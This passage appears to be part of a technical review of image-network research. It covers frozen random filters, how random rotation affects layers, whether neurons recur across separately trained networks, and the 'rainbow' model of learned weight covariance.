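By linear algebra, the frozen networks should stop improving at roughly a nine-fold expansion. A 3×3 filter that reads c channels has 9c weights, so 9c random filters are enough to build any such filter exactly. If the layer also outputs c channels, an E-fold expansion supplies Ec random filters, which reaches 9c at E = 9. Accuracy climbed steeply up to E = 8 and rose only about one point after that. Gavrikov and Keuper write that matching the range of patterns in a fully trained network takes infinitely many combinations, but a nine-fold expansion is enough for exact reconstruction.

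Above that point the frozen and trained versions can represent the same functions, so any difference between them must come from how training proceeds. Some combinations of filters are harder to learn. If the second filter in the two-pixel example were (2, 1.1), the edge detector would need weights of 15.5 and −15, and small errors in them would spoil the result. Extra random filters make such combinations unnecessary. Gavrikov and Keuper also suggest that freezing the filters prevents overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a frozen 20-layer ResNet with 128-fold expansion reached 91.89 per cent accuracy, against 91.60 for the ordinary trained network. The gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the frozen network did as well as the trained one.

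Most real networks put batch normalisation and ReLU between the spatial filters and the pointwise layer, which breaks the equivalence. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on the 20-layer network with 64-fold expansion. Frozen filters did slightly better than trained ones when nothing came in between, at 91.71 against 91.18 per cent. With both operations added, trained filters did better, at 94.72 against 93.26 per cent. This fits the argument about creases, since training can move a filter's crease but a pointwise convolution after the ReLU cannot. The gap was only 1.46 points, so a large collection of random creases did nearly as well as trained ones.

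### Covering the range of frequencies

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, offer a complementary explanation for the success of random filters. To measure which frequencies a set of filters covers, they took the strongest response of any filter at each frequency. As they added uncorrelated random filters, the set quickly covered almost the whole range. The trained pointwise layers could then select the frequencies the task needs. Saxe and colleagues had shown that a single unit with a random filter responds most strongly to one frequency, and with many such units there is a good chance that at least one responds to any given frequency the task needs.

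Cazenavette and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments support it only in part. They split every convolution of a ResNet into small spatial filters, which act on each channel separately, and a pointwise convolution, which mixes the channels. They trained some networks fully, some with only the channel mixing trainable, and some with only the spatial filters trainable. In their plots for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks with trained mixing came close to the fully trained ones and caught up when given more channels. The networks with trained spatial filters and random mixing were far behind. A random rotation also mixes channels randomly, so it disturbs the part of a convolution that these networks most needed to learn. The comparison is loose, because the layers above a rotation can adapt to it, whereas Cazenavette and colleagues froze the random mixing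 at every depth.

Each input channel had nine random 3×3 filters. Cazenavette and colleagues chose nine to keep the number of trainable weights close to that of an ordinary ResNet, but nine is also the fewest filters that can be combined to make every 3×3 filter. Accuracy dropped sharply when they gave every channel the same nine random filters instead of a different nine. This is puzzling, because the shared filters can still make any filter on any channel if they are linearly independent and nothing nonlinear comes between them and the pointwise layer. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to highly correlated filters all covering the same frequencies. Difficulty in training may also contribute, because some filters can usually be made from nine random ones only with large, precisely set weights, and with a shared set the same filters are hard to make on every channel.

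Fixed box filters, which average neighbouring pixels, lost more accuracy than the shared random set, and filters that pass each pixel through unchanged failed badly. So a network's spatial filters don't have to be learned, but they do have to be varied.

The filters don't have to cover every frequency, however. In a ConvMixer, a newer design that already separates spatial filtering from channel mixing, the learned filters densely covered the low frequencies and left out the highest ones. When Cazenavette and colleagues smoothed the random filters to remove their high frequencies too, accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. Resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer) improved by more than 25 per cent in relative terms at the largest attack size. Coverage therefore seems to matter mainly at the frequencies the task uses. Training or a suitable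 choice of random distribution can favour these frequencies.

### What the frozen-filter studies leave trained

Both studies froze the spatial filters at every depth but trained the channel mixing at every depth, so their results, including the good ones for filters deep in a ResNet-50, don't show that whole early layers can be random. In the random-feature test by Brown and colleagues, the first l layers had no trained channel mixing. The output of layer 1 therefore reached no trained mixing until layer l + 1, and by then several random layers might have lost or blurred what the task needed.

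They do bear on the very first layer. In Gavrikov and Keuper's standard ResNets, this layer is an ordinary spatial convolution on the image, so freezing the spatial filters made all of its filters random. The loss of 1.6 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 includes any loss from this. In the ConvMixers with trained mixing, Cazenavette and colleagues also left random the layer that first turns image patches into channels. A network with a random first layer can therefore lose little accuracy if trained mixing follows soon after, although random first layers did reduce accuracy in a 2014 ImageNet experiment, discussed further on.

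The first layer also provides evidence against the simplest form of the mixing view. Gavrikov and Keuper measured how varied the patterns were in the first-layer filters that the pointwise layers had built by combining random ones. With little expansion, the patterns were almost as varied as pure noise, but their variety fell to slightly below that of an ordinary trained network as expansion increased. In their pictures, one filter changes from noise into a square patch of green and then into a smooth green blob. Given enough random filters, training built structured filters from them rather than keeping a random mixture. A network may not need structured filters in its first layer, but gradient descent tends to produce them.

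### Counting dimensions

The mixing view still has to explain why a random mixture would be enough in the first layer but not in later ones. One hypothesis is that the difference comes from layer width. Assuming the likely widths for the Myrtle CNN, only its first layer has more channels than input values, and the same is true of the ResNet-18 in the stitching experiment. The later layers can't pass everything on, so they must select what to keep.

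If a layer has m neurons, each with a weight vector of length one pointing in a random direction among d inputs, it gives each input direction a total squared weight of m/d on average. This ratio is the number of channels per input number, which is about 2.4 in the first layer of the Myrtle CNN and 0.22 in the later ones. In the later layers, training can give the useful directions far more than 0.22 by putting little weight on the others. There is less to gain from this in the first layer, because even random weights cover every direction well.

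None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly, but some of their results bear on it. The standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet starts with 7×7 filters, which turn 147 input numbers into only 64 channels. Gavrikov and Keuper found that freezing the spatial filters reduced accuracy less in ResNet-50d, a variant that starts with 3×3 filters. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller filters have fewer inputs to mix, but there is another possible reason. They also found that large learned filters concentrate their weights near the centre, while mixtures of random filters spread theirs evenly. Larger random filters may therefore do worse because they lack this spatial pattern, which could be added by drawing random weights with a learned covariance. The ConvMixer results support the hypothesis more clearly. For ImageNet, the random first layer turned the 147 numbers of a 7×7 patch into 512 channels,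 and the networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Another experiment by Gavrikov and Keuper shows that the ratio of channels to inputs can't be the whole explanation. They widened a 20-layer ResNet that had added pointwise layers but no expansion, and frozen random filters matched the accuracy of trained ones once the starting width reached about 128 channels. Widening every layer increases inputs and outputs together, so the ratio stayed at one channel for every nine input numbers in most layers above the first. If only the ratio mattered, the accuracy gap should have remained.

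Tolerance of random weights may instead depend on how many channels a layer has relative to the number of directions the task needs, and that number need not grow as the network gets wider. The first layer would then tolerate random weights because a small patch contains few useful directions and 64 channels are enough to capture them. A deep layer would also tolerate them if it were wide enough. Rotating the same deep layer in networks of increasing width would test this, since the damage should shrink as the width grows.

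## The view that individual neurons carry learned meaning, early layers included

Trained first layers look much alike. We would not expect this if early layers only had to mix the image, because any set of filters would then work as well as a rotated copy of it. In AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, the first layer has filters of 11×11 pixels. After training, many of them are striped patches that respond to edges at one angle, and others are blobs that respond to one colour. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams show the 64 first-layer filters of a trained AlexNet beside a randomly rotated version of them. Hardly any edge detectors are visible in the rotated version.

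The edge detectors still exist as weighted sums of the rotated filters, so CKA and other measures that ignore rotation treat the two versions as identical. A filter that looks meaningful to a person may also not matter to how the network works. A better test is whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising what a neuron responds to.

### Pairing the neurons of two networks

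Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks, close to AlexNet in design, on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four reached just under 59 per cent accuracy. The researchers recorded each channel's activity across the validation images and correlated it with the activity of every channel in the same layer of another network.

They then paired the neurons in two ways. The first method pairs each neuron with the one it correlates with most, even if several neurons share a partner. The second pairs neurons one-to-one to maximize the total correlation. Permutation correlation, the measure that Brown and colleagues use, is the average correlation under one-to-one pairing.

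With both methods, the average match was best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. Some first-layer neurons had a counterpart in the second network with a correlation close to 1, while for others the closest match reached only about 0.3. So only some first-layer filters recur from one network to the next. The choice of measure made little difference, since seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships.

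Where the two methods disagreed, one-to-one pairing often gave a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because networks use different numbers of neurons to cover the same subspace. If one network covers faces with six neurons and another with five, one-to-one pairing matches the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one. They conclude that networks share small subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them. This only partly supports the view that individual neurons carry learned meaning. Mixing the neurons that span one subspace might do little harm, but a random rotation of the whole layer also mixes neurons from different subspaces.

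Even a good match has to be compared with a baseline, because each first-layer neuron was matched against 96 candidates that all responded to the same photographs. The best of them would have been fairly similar to it even if the neuron axes had no special status.

### Rotating one network by degrees

Khosla and Williams supply a baseline by rotating one of the two trained networks. Let X and Y hold the activity of a layer in each network, with one row per image and one column per neuron. They draw a random rotation Q and apply only a fraction α of it,

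Q<sup>α</sup> = exp(α log Q),

where exp and log are the matrix versions of the usual functions. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and Q<sup>α</sup> makes each turn through α times its original angle. At α = 0 the layer keeps its own axes, and at α = 1 it has random ones. For each α they pair the neurons of XQ<sup>α</sup> with those of Y and record the average correlation. Every distance between images stays the same throughout, so any change in the match must come from the axes.

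Their score also works for layers of different sizes, because it lets a neuron split its weight among several partners. A simpler rule, which matches each neuron to its best partner, can mislead. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and share none, and network Z has all six. Under the simpler rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly, although they don't match each other at all. Khosla and Williams make every neuron of both networks count equally, which gives Z a match of 0.5 with each. For layers of equal size, their score is the ordinary one-to-one average.

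They compared pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, a ResNet20 with a VGG16 (an older design without residual connections), and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. They tested an early and a late layer in each case. In every comparison, the match fell gradually as α increased. The axes of separately trained networks therefore have something in common, even across designs and datasets. The results are shown only as curves, and they don't establish whether early or late layers depend more on their axes.

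Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of larger networks trained on ImageNet, using the activity at the centre of each channel. The networks in each pair had the same design but different starting weights. Neuron-by-neuron matches were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. They then applied a full random rotation to one network of each pair. The percentages in the table must be relative to the rotated score, since some exceed 100.

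| Network | Match with original axes, lowest and highest layer | Match after rotation, lowest and highest layer | Advantage of original axes, lowest and highest layer | Upper limit on the advantage in the layer that matches best after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202, 0.721 | 0.154, 0.581 | 10%, 202% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225, 0.791 | 0.143, 0.739 | 3%, 181% | 7% |
| VGG16 | 0.288, 0.746 | 0.181, 0.599 | 22%, 81% | 25% |
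| VGG19 | 0.292, 0.799 | 0.171, 0.562 | 42%, 90% | 42% |

The last column is derived from the others. In ResNet50, the layer that matches best after rotation scores 0.739. Before rotation it can't have scored more than 0.791, the highest value for any layer, so its original axes improved its match by at most 7 per cent. In other layers of the same network, the improvement was up to 181 per cent. In all four networks, the original axes make relatively little difference to the layer that matches best after rotation. That layer is probably an early one, because early layers match best before rotation.

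If so, early neurons match well largely because early layers arrange images similarly, and a rotation doesn't change that arrangement. But the comparison depends on using percentages. In VGG19, the advantage in that layer is about 0.24 in absolute terms, a large part of the total score.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding beyond these designs. It reports that axes match between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers vision, hearing and the corresponding areas of the cortex. Kapoor and colleagues describe an earlier version of its network results as concerning the penultimate layer, so the study provides little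 evidence about early layers.

### What a fall in the match can hide

If the correlation between two networks' neurons falls after a random rotation, the axes are not arbitrary, but this can happen even when individual neurons have no counterparts in the other network. Suppose we measure activity after the ReLU, where it is never negative, and every neuron in both networks responds more strongly to high-contrast images. Suppose also that this shared response accounts for half of each neuron's variance and the other half is unique to that neuron. Any neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.5 with any neuron in the other, although they have no other feature in common. A random rotation replaces each neuron with a weighted mix of neurons, which is as likely to have a negative weight on the shared response as a positive one, so the average correlation drops to about zero.

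Real layers are less extreme than this example, since their matches stay well above zero after rotation. But the example is a reason to also rotate untrained networks, which share contrast responses but have learned no features. de Varda and colleagues did this for language models and found that the small advantage of the original axes was close to zero at the start and grew during training. This suggests the advantage is learned, but they measured the residual stream, which has no ReLU on each axis, so the result doesn't rule out a shared response in image networks.

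### Why random networks can match better than trained ones

Brown and colleagues used the same kind of pairing and came to a less favourable conclusion. In an infinitely wide network, the randomness of the starting weights averages out, so two networks should contain the same neurons in a different order. Permutation correlation, which measures the match, should therefore approach 1 as real networks get wider. But when they widened a ResNet20 by up to 32 times and trained pairs of networks at each width, the average permutation correlation across all layers remained nearly constant.

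This was surprising because earlier studies seemed to show that networks become more alike as they get wider. Those studies reordered the neurons of one network to match another, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the error along the way rose by less than 2 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that even without reordering, the rise shrinks with width. Averaging a trained network with a random one whose weights were the same size also did less damage in wider networks. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights better, so a small rise in error is weak evidence that two networks' neurons correspond.

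They also found that two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained networks at every width except the narrowest. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of neurons.

This result and the partial-rotation result can both be true because they use different baselines. A match depends partly on how the two layers' activity varies as a whole and partly on how well their axes line up. Rotating a trained network changes only the axes, while replacing it with an untrained network also changes how the activity varies as a whole, including the number of dimensions in which it varies.

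The number of dimensions in which activity varies strongly affects the score. Suppose each of two layers has 64 neurons that respond along random directions. If activity varies equally in just two dimensions, a neuron and its closest match in the other layer are less than three degrees apart on average, with a correlation above 0.99. If it varies equally in 50 dimensions, the closest match has a correlation of only about 0.33. An untrained network might resemble the two-dimensional case if its neurons respond mainly to overall brightness and contrast. Training could then lower the score by spreading activity over more dimensions, while also bringing the axes into partial agreement. Brown and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

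However, Kapoor and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones and found the opposite. Untrained networks scored lower on all three of their measures, including neuron matching. On a measure that allows any rotation, training raised the average match by 145 per cent in the first half of the network and by 494 per cent in the second half. The choice of baseline can't explain this conflict.

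Several differences in method might explain why the results disagree. Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers of ResNet20 variants and defined permutation correlation with covariances. If they did not standardise each neuron first, the most variable neurons would dominate the score. Kapoor and colleagues used correlations at the centre of the image in other network designs. ImageNet is unlikely to be the only reason, because Kapoor and colleagues report that their results also hold on CIFAR-100. Until someone computes both scores on the same networks, it is unclear whether training generally makes neurons more alike. Either way, the rotated baseline is more informative about axes, because it changes nothing else.

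A low match can also underestimate how much two networks have in common. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, study networks that represent more features than they have neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture of features. If one network has a neuron for a single feature and another has a neuron that mixes this feature equally with two others, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3 (about 0.58), even when both networks represent all the same features.

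Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and hardly any neuron had a close counterpart in the other network. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate mixed activity into individual features. Matching these features instead of neurons raised the matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and also raised it in the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet. So the decline in neuron matching with depth may partly reflect different mixtures of the same features. This wouldn't make a deep layer's axes arbitrary, because the layers above it have adapted to one particular mixture.

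### What makes the axes special

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird found that activity clusters around whichever directions the activation function singles out. Bird used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. One had 24 neurons and an activation function that singled out 48 directions. To locate the clusters, Bird swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the plane containing two such directions and measured the share of images whose activity fell inside the cone.

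The count peaked at the chosen directions only after training. The layer Bird measured had no activation function immediately before it, so the function could not have clustered the activity by itself. The weights before that layer must have changed during training to produce the clusters. The clustering was uneven, and many planes contained almost no activity.

An activation function can explain why a network has special axes, but not why two networks would put the same features on them. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a reason. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's pre-activations into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each neuron is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi prove that when two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and the task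 is hard enough, they are also strongly aligned. The theorem of Godfrey and colleagues helps explain why, because a linear map can relate the networks both before and after a ReLU only if it just reorders the neurons and rescales them by positive factors.

The new theorem concerns minimal solutions to hard tasks, and such solutions presumably have no redundant neurons. The first layer of the Myrtle CNN probably isn't minimal, since it seems to have more channels than input values. So the theorem gives little reason to expect first-layer neurons to recur, even though neurons recur most reliably in that layer.

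Image statistics are a more likely cause in the first layers, since a network trained on photographs encounters edges from its first batch, whatever the classes are. Kapoor and colleagues tracked the match between networks during training and found that nearly all of it appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute it to the shared inputs and architecture, not to the solution the networks eventually reach. When they showed the trained networks unusual images from 17 other datasets, early layers stayed closely aligned, while deeper layers diverged more as the images became less like the training data.

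Neurons can also specialise because doing so helps the network perform its task. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters. The correct answer depended on a different input direction in each cluster, so a network had to learn which direction mattered in each one. About 16 per cent of the active ReLU neurons had weights that closely fitted one cluster, combining its location with the direction that mattered there. Almost no neurons with randomly oriented weights fitted a cluster this closely. About two thirds of the specialised neurons received most of their activation from their own cluster.

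A random rotation would preserve the covariance of these weights but blend neurons from different clusters. Keeping the clusters separate can matter for learning. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with a method that learns a single set of important directions for all the data. The two did about equally well with one or two clusters, but with more clusters the networks needed less data than the other method. The networks were not trained on images and had no early or late layers, so the study shows only that individual neurons can carry something beyond the directions they jointly cover. If patches of photographs fall into similar clusters, the same could be true of an early vision layer.

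### Neurons that recur and neurons that are needed

If learned neurons matter, rotation should do some harm in any layer, because it replaces them with blends. The first layers tolerate rotation best, even though their neurons match best across networks. If a network always depended on the neurons that recur across networks, we would expect rotation to harm the first layers most.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested networks' dependence on the axes more directly. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, some with the AlexNet design and some with the Myrtle CNN design that Brown and colleagues rotated. During training, an extra loss term pushed the neurons of one layer towards or away from those of a trained reference network. In every layer, including the first, networks pushed towards the reference classified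 more accurately than those pushed away from it. The gap widened with depth, as the damage from rotation does.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of the axes. Pushing a network towards a trained reference gives it information about a solution that works, while pushing a network away forces it to avoid that solution. The matching score also falls if the layer's overall arrangement of images changes, so the push away may have damaged that arrangement as well as the axes. A fairer comparison would push both groups of networks towards the same reference, but rotate the reference's axes for one group. The depth trend still suggests that unusual neurons do less harm in early layers, even when the layer can train along with the rest of the network.

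The simplest way to reconcile these results is to suppose that the same early neurons appear in different networks because of what photographs contain, even though later layers could work nearly as well with mixtures of them. In deeper layers, the neurons vary more between networks, but each network depends more on the particular neurons it has. On this account, rotation does harm because it mixes learned neurons, but it does little harm in the first layers because later layers can easily recover what they need from the mixtures.

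One could check this by rotating each layer of a network and measuring how much the rotation reduces the match between its neurons and those of a second network, and how much accuracy is still lost after retraining. If rotating the first layer sharply reduced the match but hardly changed accuracy after retraining, that would suggest that training produced the layer's edge detectors but the network does not need them.

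## The view that training sets the covariance of early weights and leaves the rest random

A rotated layer and a layer of random weights both lack the neurons that training produced, but only the rotated layer still amplifies the input directions learned in training. Those directions may be nearly all that a layer learns. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained layer as a set of random features whose weights follow a learned covariance. The covariance determines how strongly the layer amplifies each input direction, and the weights are otherwise random.

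### The rainbow model

If a layer has n neurons and each row of W holds the weights of one neuron, its weight covariance is

C = W<sup>T</sup>W / n.

For an input direction v of length one, v<sup>T</sup>Cv is the average squared weight that the neurons put on that direction. The layer amplifies directions where this number is large and ignores those where it is close to zero.

In the Gaussian version of the model, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. This is the same as writing

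W = G C<sup>1/2</sup>,

where the entries of G are independent standard normal numbers and C<sup>1/2</sup> is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The input meets C<sup>1/2</sup> first, which stretches the useful directions and shrinks the others. If C has only 30 large eigenvalues, the layer has in effect reduced its input to about 30 numbers. Then G takes many random combinations of those numbers, and the nonlinear function σ turns them into new features, so the dimension goes up again. Training shapes only C.

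Independent draws make wide layers predictable. The similarity of two images x and x′, as measured by the layer's activity, is an average over neurons:

k(x, x′) = (1/n) [σ(w₁·x)σ(w₁·x′) + … + σ(w<sub>n</sub>·x)σ(w<sub>n</sub>·x′)].

This average approaches a fixed value as n grows, by the law of large numbers. Guth and colleagues show that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Two wide layers with the same C therefore give nearly the same similarity for every pair of images. These similarities determine all lengths and angles, so the two layers' activities can differ only by a rotation and a small error.

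The next layer has to allow for that rotation. Suppose the first layer's activity is φ(x) in one network and Aφ(x) in another, where A is a rotation. A second-layer neuron with weights w in the first network corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second, because Aw · Aφ(x) = w · φ(x). If the second-layer weights have covariance C in the first network, they must therefore have covariance ACA<sup>T</sup> in the second, which amplifies the same features along rotated axes. Weights drawn with covariance C would amplify the wrong combinations of first-layer neurons in the second network. Guth and colleagues prove that, with this alignment at every layer, deep networks drawn from the model all approach the same function as their layers get wider.

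The model can also explain why Brown and colleagues found that neurons in wider networks do not match one-to-one any better. In a space with many dimensions, two sets of independent draws contain few close pairs, even if both sets are large. According to Guth and colleagues, the error after the best reordering of neurons shrinks with width, but much more slowly when the input dimension is large, while their bound for the best rotation does not depend on the input dimension. When they widened trained networks, the mismatch after the best rotation fell in every layer of their CIFAR-10 networks and in all but the last few layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Networks can therefore become similar up to a rotation at widths far too small for their neurons to match one-to-one.

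### Drawing new networks from a trained one

The main test of the Gaussian version used scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets. Each channel passes through one low-frequency filter and four filters that respond to stripes at different angles, and training sets only the weights that combine the results across channels. The nonlinear function takes the size of a complex number and discards its phase, with a skip connection around it. A scattering network with seven hidden layers reached 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about as much as a 20-layer ResNet. Guth and colleagues then built new networks as follows:

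1. Estimate each layer's covariance from the weights of one trained network.
2. Draw random weights for the first layer with the covariance of the trained first layer.
3. Pass the training images through the new layer, and find the rotation that best aligns its activity with that of the trained layer.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly and draw its weights. Continue up the network.
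5. Rotate the trained classifier to fit the last layer.

Building the new network involves no gradient training. At the largest width, it reached 85 per cent accuracy, or 89 per cent with a retrained classifier, against 92 per cent for the trained network. Over a 32-fold range of widths, the new networks came closer to the trained ones as width increased.

The 7-point drop in accuracy nearly doubles the error rate, from 8 to 15 per cent, so the covariance doesn't capture everything. It is also unclear how much of the remaining 85 per cent accuracy is due to the covariance. Guth and colleagues note that most methods based on unlearned convolutional kernels stay below 83 per cent, but they also cite one that reaches 90. A better baseline would be the same scattering network with plain random weights, because the wavelets may provide much of the accuracy by themselves.

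Their measurements during training are more direct evidence that the rest stays random. They tracked the weights of all the neurons along each principal direction of the final covariance. The weights grew along the leading directions, but the proportions between neurons hardly changed from their random starting values. The trained weights were roughly the initial weights with some directions amplified, and undoing the amplification nearly recovered the initial weights. So neurons in these networks differ from one another mostly because of their random start.

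Training amplified only a few directions. In a smaller scattering network with three hidden layers, about 30 directions in a layer of width 128 accounted for almost all the accuracy. In the seven-layer network, Guth and colleagues approximated the learned directions without labels by taking the directions in which a layer's input varies most. This worked better in earlier layers than in deeper ones. An early layer's covariance may therefore depend mainly on what photographs look like, and less on the classes the network has to tell apart.

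### What a rotation keeps and what it destroys

Guth and colleagues didn't rotate and retrain a network, but one can derive what their model implies for that experiment. Any weight matrix has a singular value decomposition W = UΣV<sup>T</sup>. The columns of V are input directions, Σ gives the strength with which the layer amplifies each one, and U spreads the results over the neurons. After a rotation O,

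OW = (OU)ΣV<sup>T</sup>.

The rotation keeps Σ and V, which determine the covariance VΣ²V<sup>T</sup>/n, but it replaces U with a random matrix.

The new neuron i has the weights O<sub>i1</sub>w₁ + … + O<sub>in</sub>w<sub>n</sub>, a random mixture of all the old neurons' weights. In a wide layer, any few entries of a random rotation are close to independent normal numbers with variance 1/n. The new neuron's weights are therefore approximately a draw from a normal distribution with covariance C, whatever the old neurons looked like. The approximation is good if the layer has many more neurons than directions it amplifies. A rotation thus turns a wide trained layer into one very close to a layer of the Gaussian rainbow model. The rotation preserves C exactly, while a fresh random draw would match it only on average.

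Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the first responds only to input 1 and the second only to input 2. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees gives (3, −1)/√2 and (3, 1)/√2. Both new neurons respond to both inputs, but the squared weights on input 1 still add up to 9 and those on input 2 to 1, so the layer still amplifies input 1 three times as strongly as input 2.

Biases are less robust to rotation. A rotation O changes the bias vector b to Ob, which keeps the sum of the squared biases but not their signs. Suppose every neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only when its filter matches the patch well. After a random rotation of a wide layer, the biases roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and about half are positive. The layer's activity is no longer sparse, although its weight covariance is the same. Guth and colleagues left biases out of their networks,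 so their experiments can't show how much this matters.

With batch normalisation, the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after normalisation. In the Myrtle CNN that Brown and colleagues rotated, normalisation comes between the convolution and the ReLU. In the two-neuron example, with inputs of equal variance, normalisation would give both original neurons the same spread and so cancel the ratio of 3 to 1. But if the rotation came first, both new neurons would already have the same spread, and the ratio would survive. The rotation would then change what the layer amplifies. Brown and colleagues describe rotating the pre-activations, which come after normalisation, so they preserved the covariance of the weights as rescaled by normalisation. The scattering networks avoid this problem because they normalise after the nonlinear function.

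The next layer can cancel a rotation applied after the nonlinear function, so such a rotation may do almost no harm even deep in a network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports an experiment on an AlexNet trained to recognise places, with everything up to the last pooling layer frozen and the fully connected layers above reset and retrained. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activity and 51.7 per cent with the activity randomly rotated.

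### Why rotated layers did little better than random ones

If the Myrtle CNN followed the Gaussian model closely, a rotation before the ReLU should also do little harm, in later layers as well as the first ones. Guth and colleagues similarly conclude that the nonlinear function in their own networks can act along random directions if the next layer is aligned. But Brown and colleagues found that rotated layers raised the error about as much as plain random ones.

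The conflict may be smaller than it sounds. A 7-point loss counts as keeping most of the performance in one paper and might well count as significant degradation in the other. But this difference in wording wouldn't explain why the rotated layers did little better than the random ones.

Width is one possible reason, because the scattering networks matched the model closely only when they were wide. The Myrtle CNN probably has between 64 and 512 channels per layer. But the scattering network whose training Guth and colleagues tracked had 512 neurons in its fourth layer, so the widths of the two kinds of network overlap. The number of directions a layer has to amplify also matters. A neuron with a 3×3 filter takes nine numbers from each input channel, whereas one in a scattering network takes five, so the Myrtle CNN may need to be wider to match the model as closely.

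The fixed wavelets are probably more important. Suppose that half of a layer's neurons detect horizontal stripes and the other half vertical stripes. The covariance shows only that the layer gives both patterns equal weight. A Gaussian draw with this covariance gives each neuron random amounts of both, so most neurons respond to a blend, and a rotation has the same effect. In a scattering network, the wavelets separate the angles before any random mixing, and randomising the channel weights can't undo that. Guth and colleagues say their approximation depends critically on the wavelets, because a single Gaussian can't produce the selective spatial filters that ordinary networks learn. When they repeated the analysis on scattering networks trained on ImageNet, the Gaussian model was inadequate at practical widths even with wavelets. They suggest a mixture of Gaussians, which could describe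 a layer with distinct groups of neurons.

Stripe detectors are most obvious in the first layer of an ordinary network, yet rotating that layer does the least harm, presumably because later layers can repair the blending. In the scattering networks, the first layer's weights looked less Gaussian than those of most other layers, but replacing them with Gaussian draws still worked. So the first layer's tolerance of rotation isn't good evidence that its learned weights were random apart from their covariance.

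Depth may also account for some of the disagreement. If a layer had learned only its covariance, dividing the covariance out of the weights would leave noise. Guth and colleagues did this and counted the eigenvalues outside the range expected for noise. These eigenvalues made up 2 per cent of the total in layer 2, 4 per cent in layer 4 and 8 per cent in layer 6. Deeper layers seem to have learned more structure that a rotation would destroy. This fits the trend in the Myrtle CNN, although the proportions are small and don't translate directly into accuracy.

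### Filters drawn from a learned covariance

Spatial filters allow a cleaner comparison between a covariance and the individual filters it was estimated from. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, studied ConvMixer and similar networks, where each spatial filter acts on a single channel. A 9×9 filter therefore has 81 weights, and the covariance is an 81×81 table of how the weights at different positions vary together. They estimated this covariance for each layer of a trained network and drew new filters from a normal distribution with the same covariance. They then either froze the new filters or trained them, and trained the rest of the network from scratch.

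After ten epochs on ImageNet, a 12-layer ConvMixer with 512 channels gave these results:

| Starting spatial filters | Accuracy with filters frozen (%) | Accuracy with filters trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Random, with covariance from a trained network of the same width | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| Random, with covariance from a trained network with 64 channels | 52.7 | 55.2 |
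| Random, with covariance from a formula | 52.4 | 55.5 |
| Copied from a trained network | 54.4 | 55.1 |

With frozen filters, copying the trained filters gained 7 points over standard random ones, and copying only their statistics gained 6. Those statistics included the filters' average, but Trockman and colleagues found that setting it to zero changed little, so nearly all the benefit of the learned filters came from their covariance. The formula, which needs no trained network, makes neighbouring weights similar and concentrates the variation near the centre of the filter, more tightly in early layers than in later ones.

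The advantage lasted in longer training. After 50 epochs on ImageNet, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also has large filters, reached 64.2 per cent accuracy with frozen random filters and 75.2 with frozen filters drawn using the formula, close to the 76.0 of ordinary training. In the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto, the formula raised accuracy with frozen filters from 51.4 to 64.5 per cent, but ordinary training reached 70.0. In some networks, but not all, a good covariance can replace most of the training of these filters.

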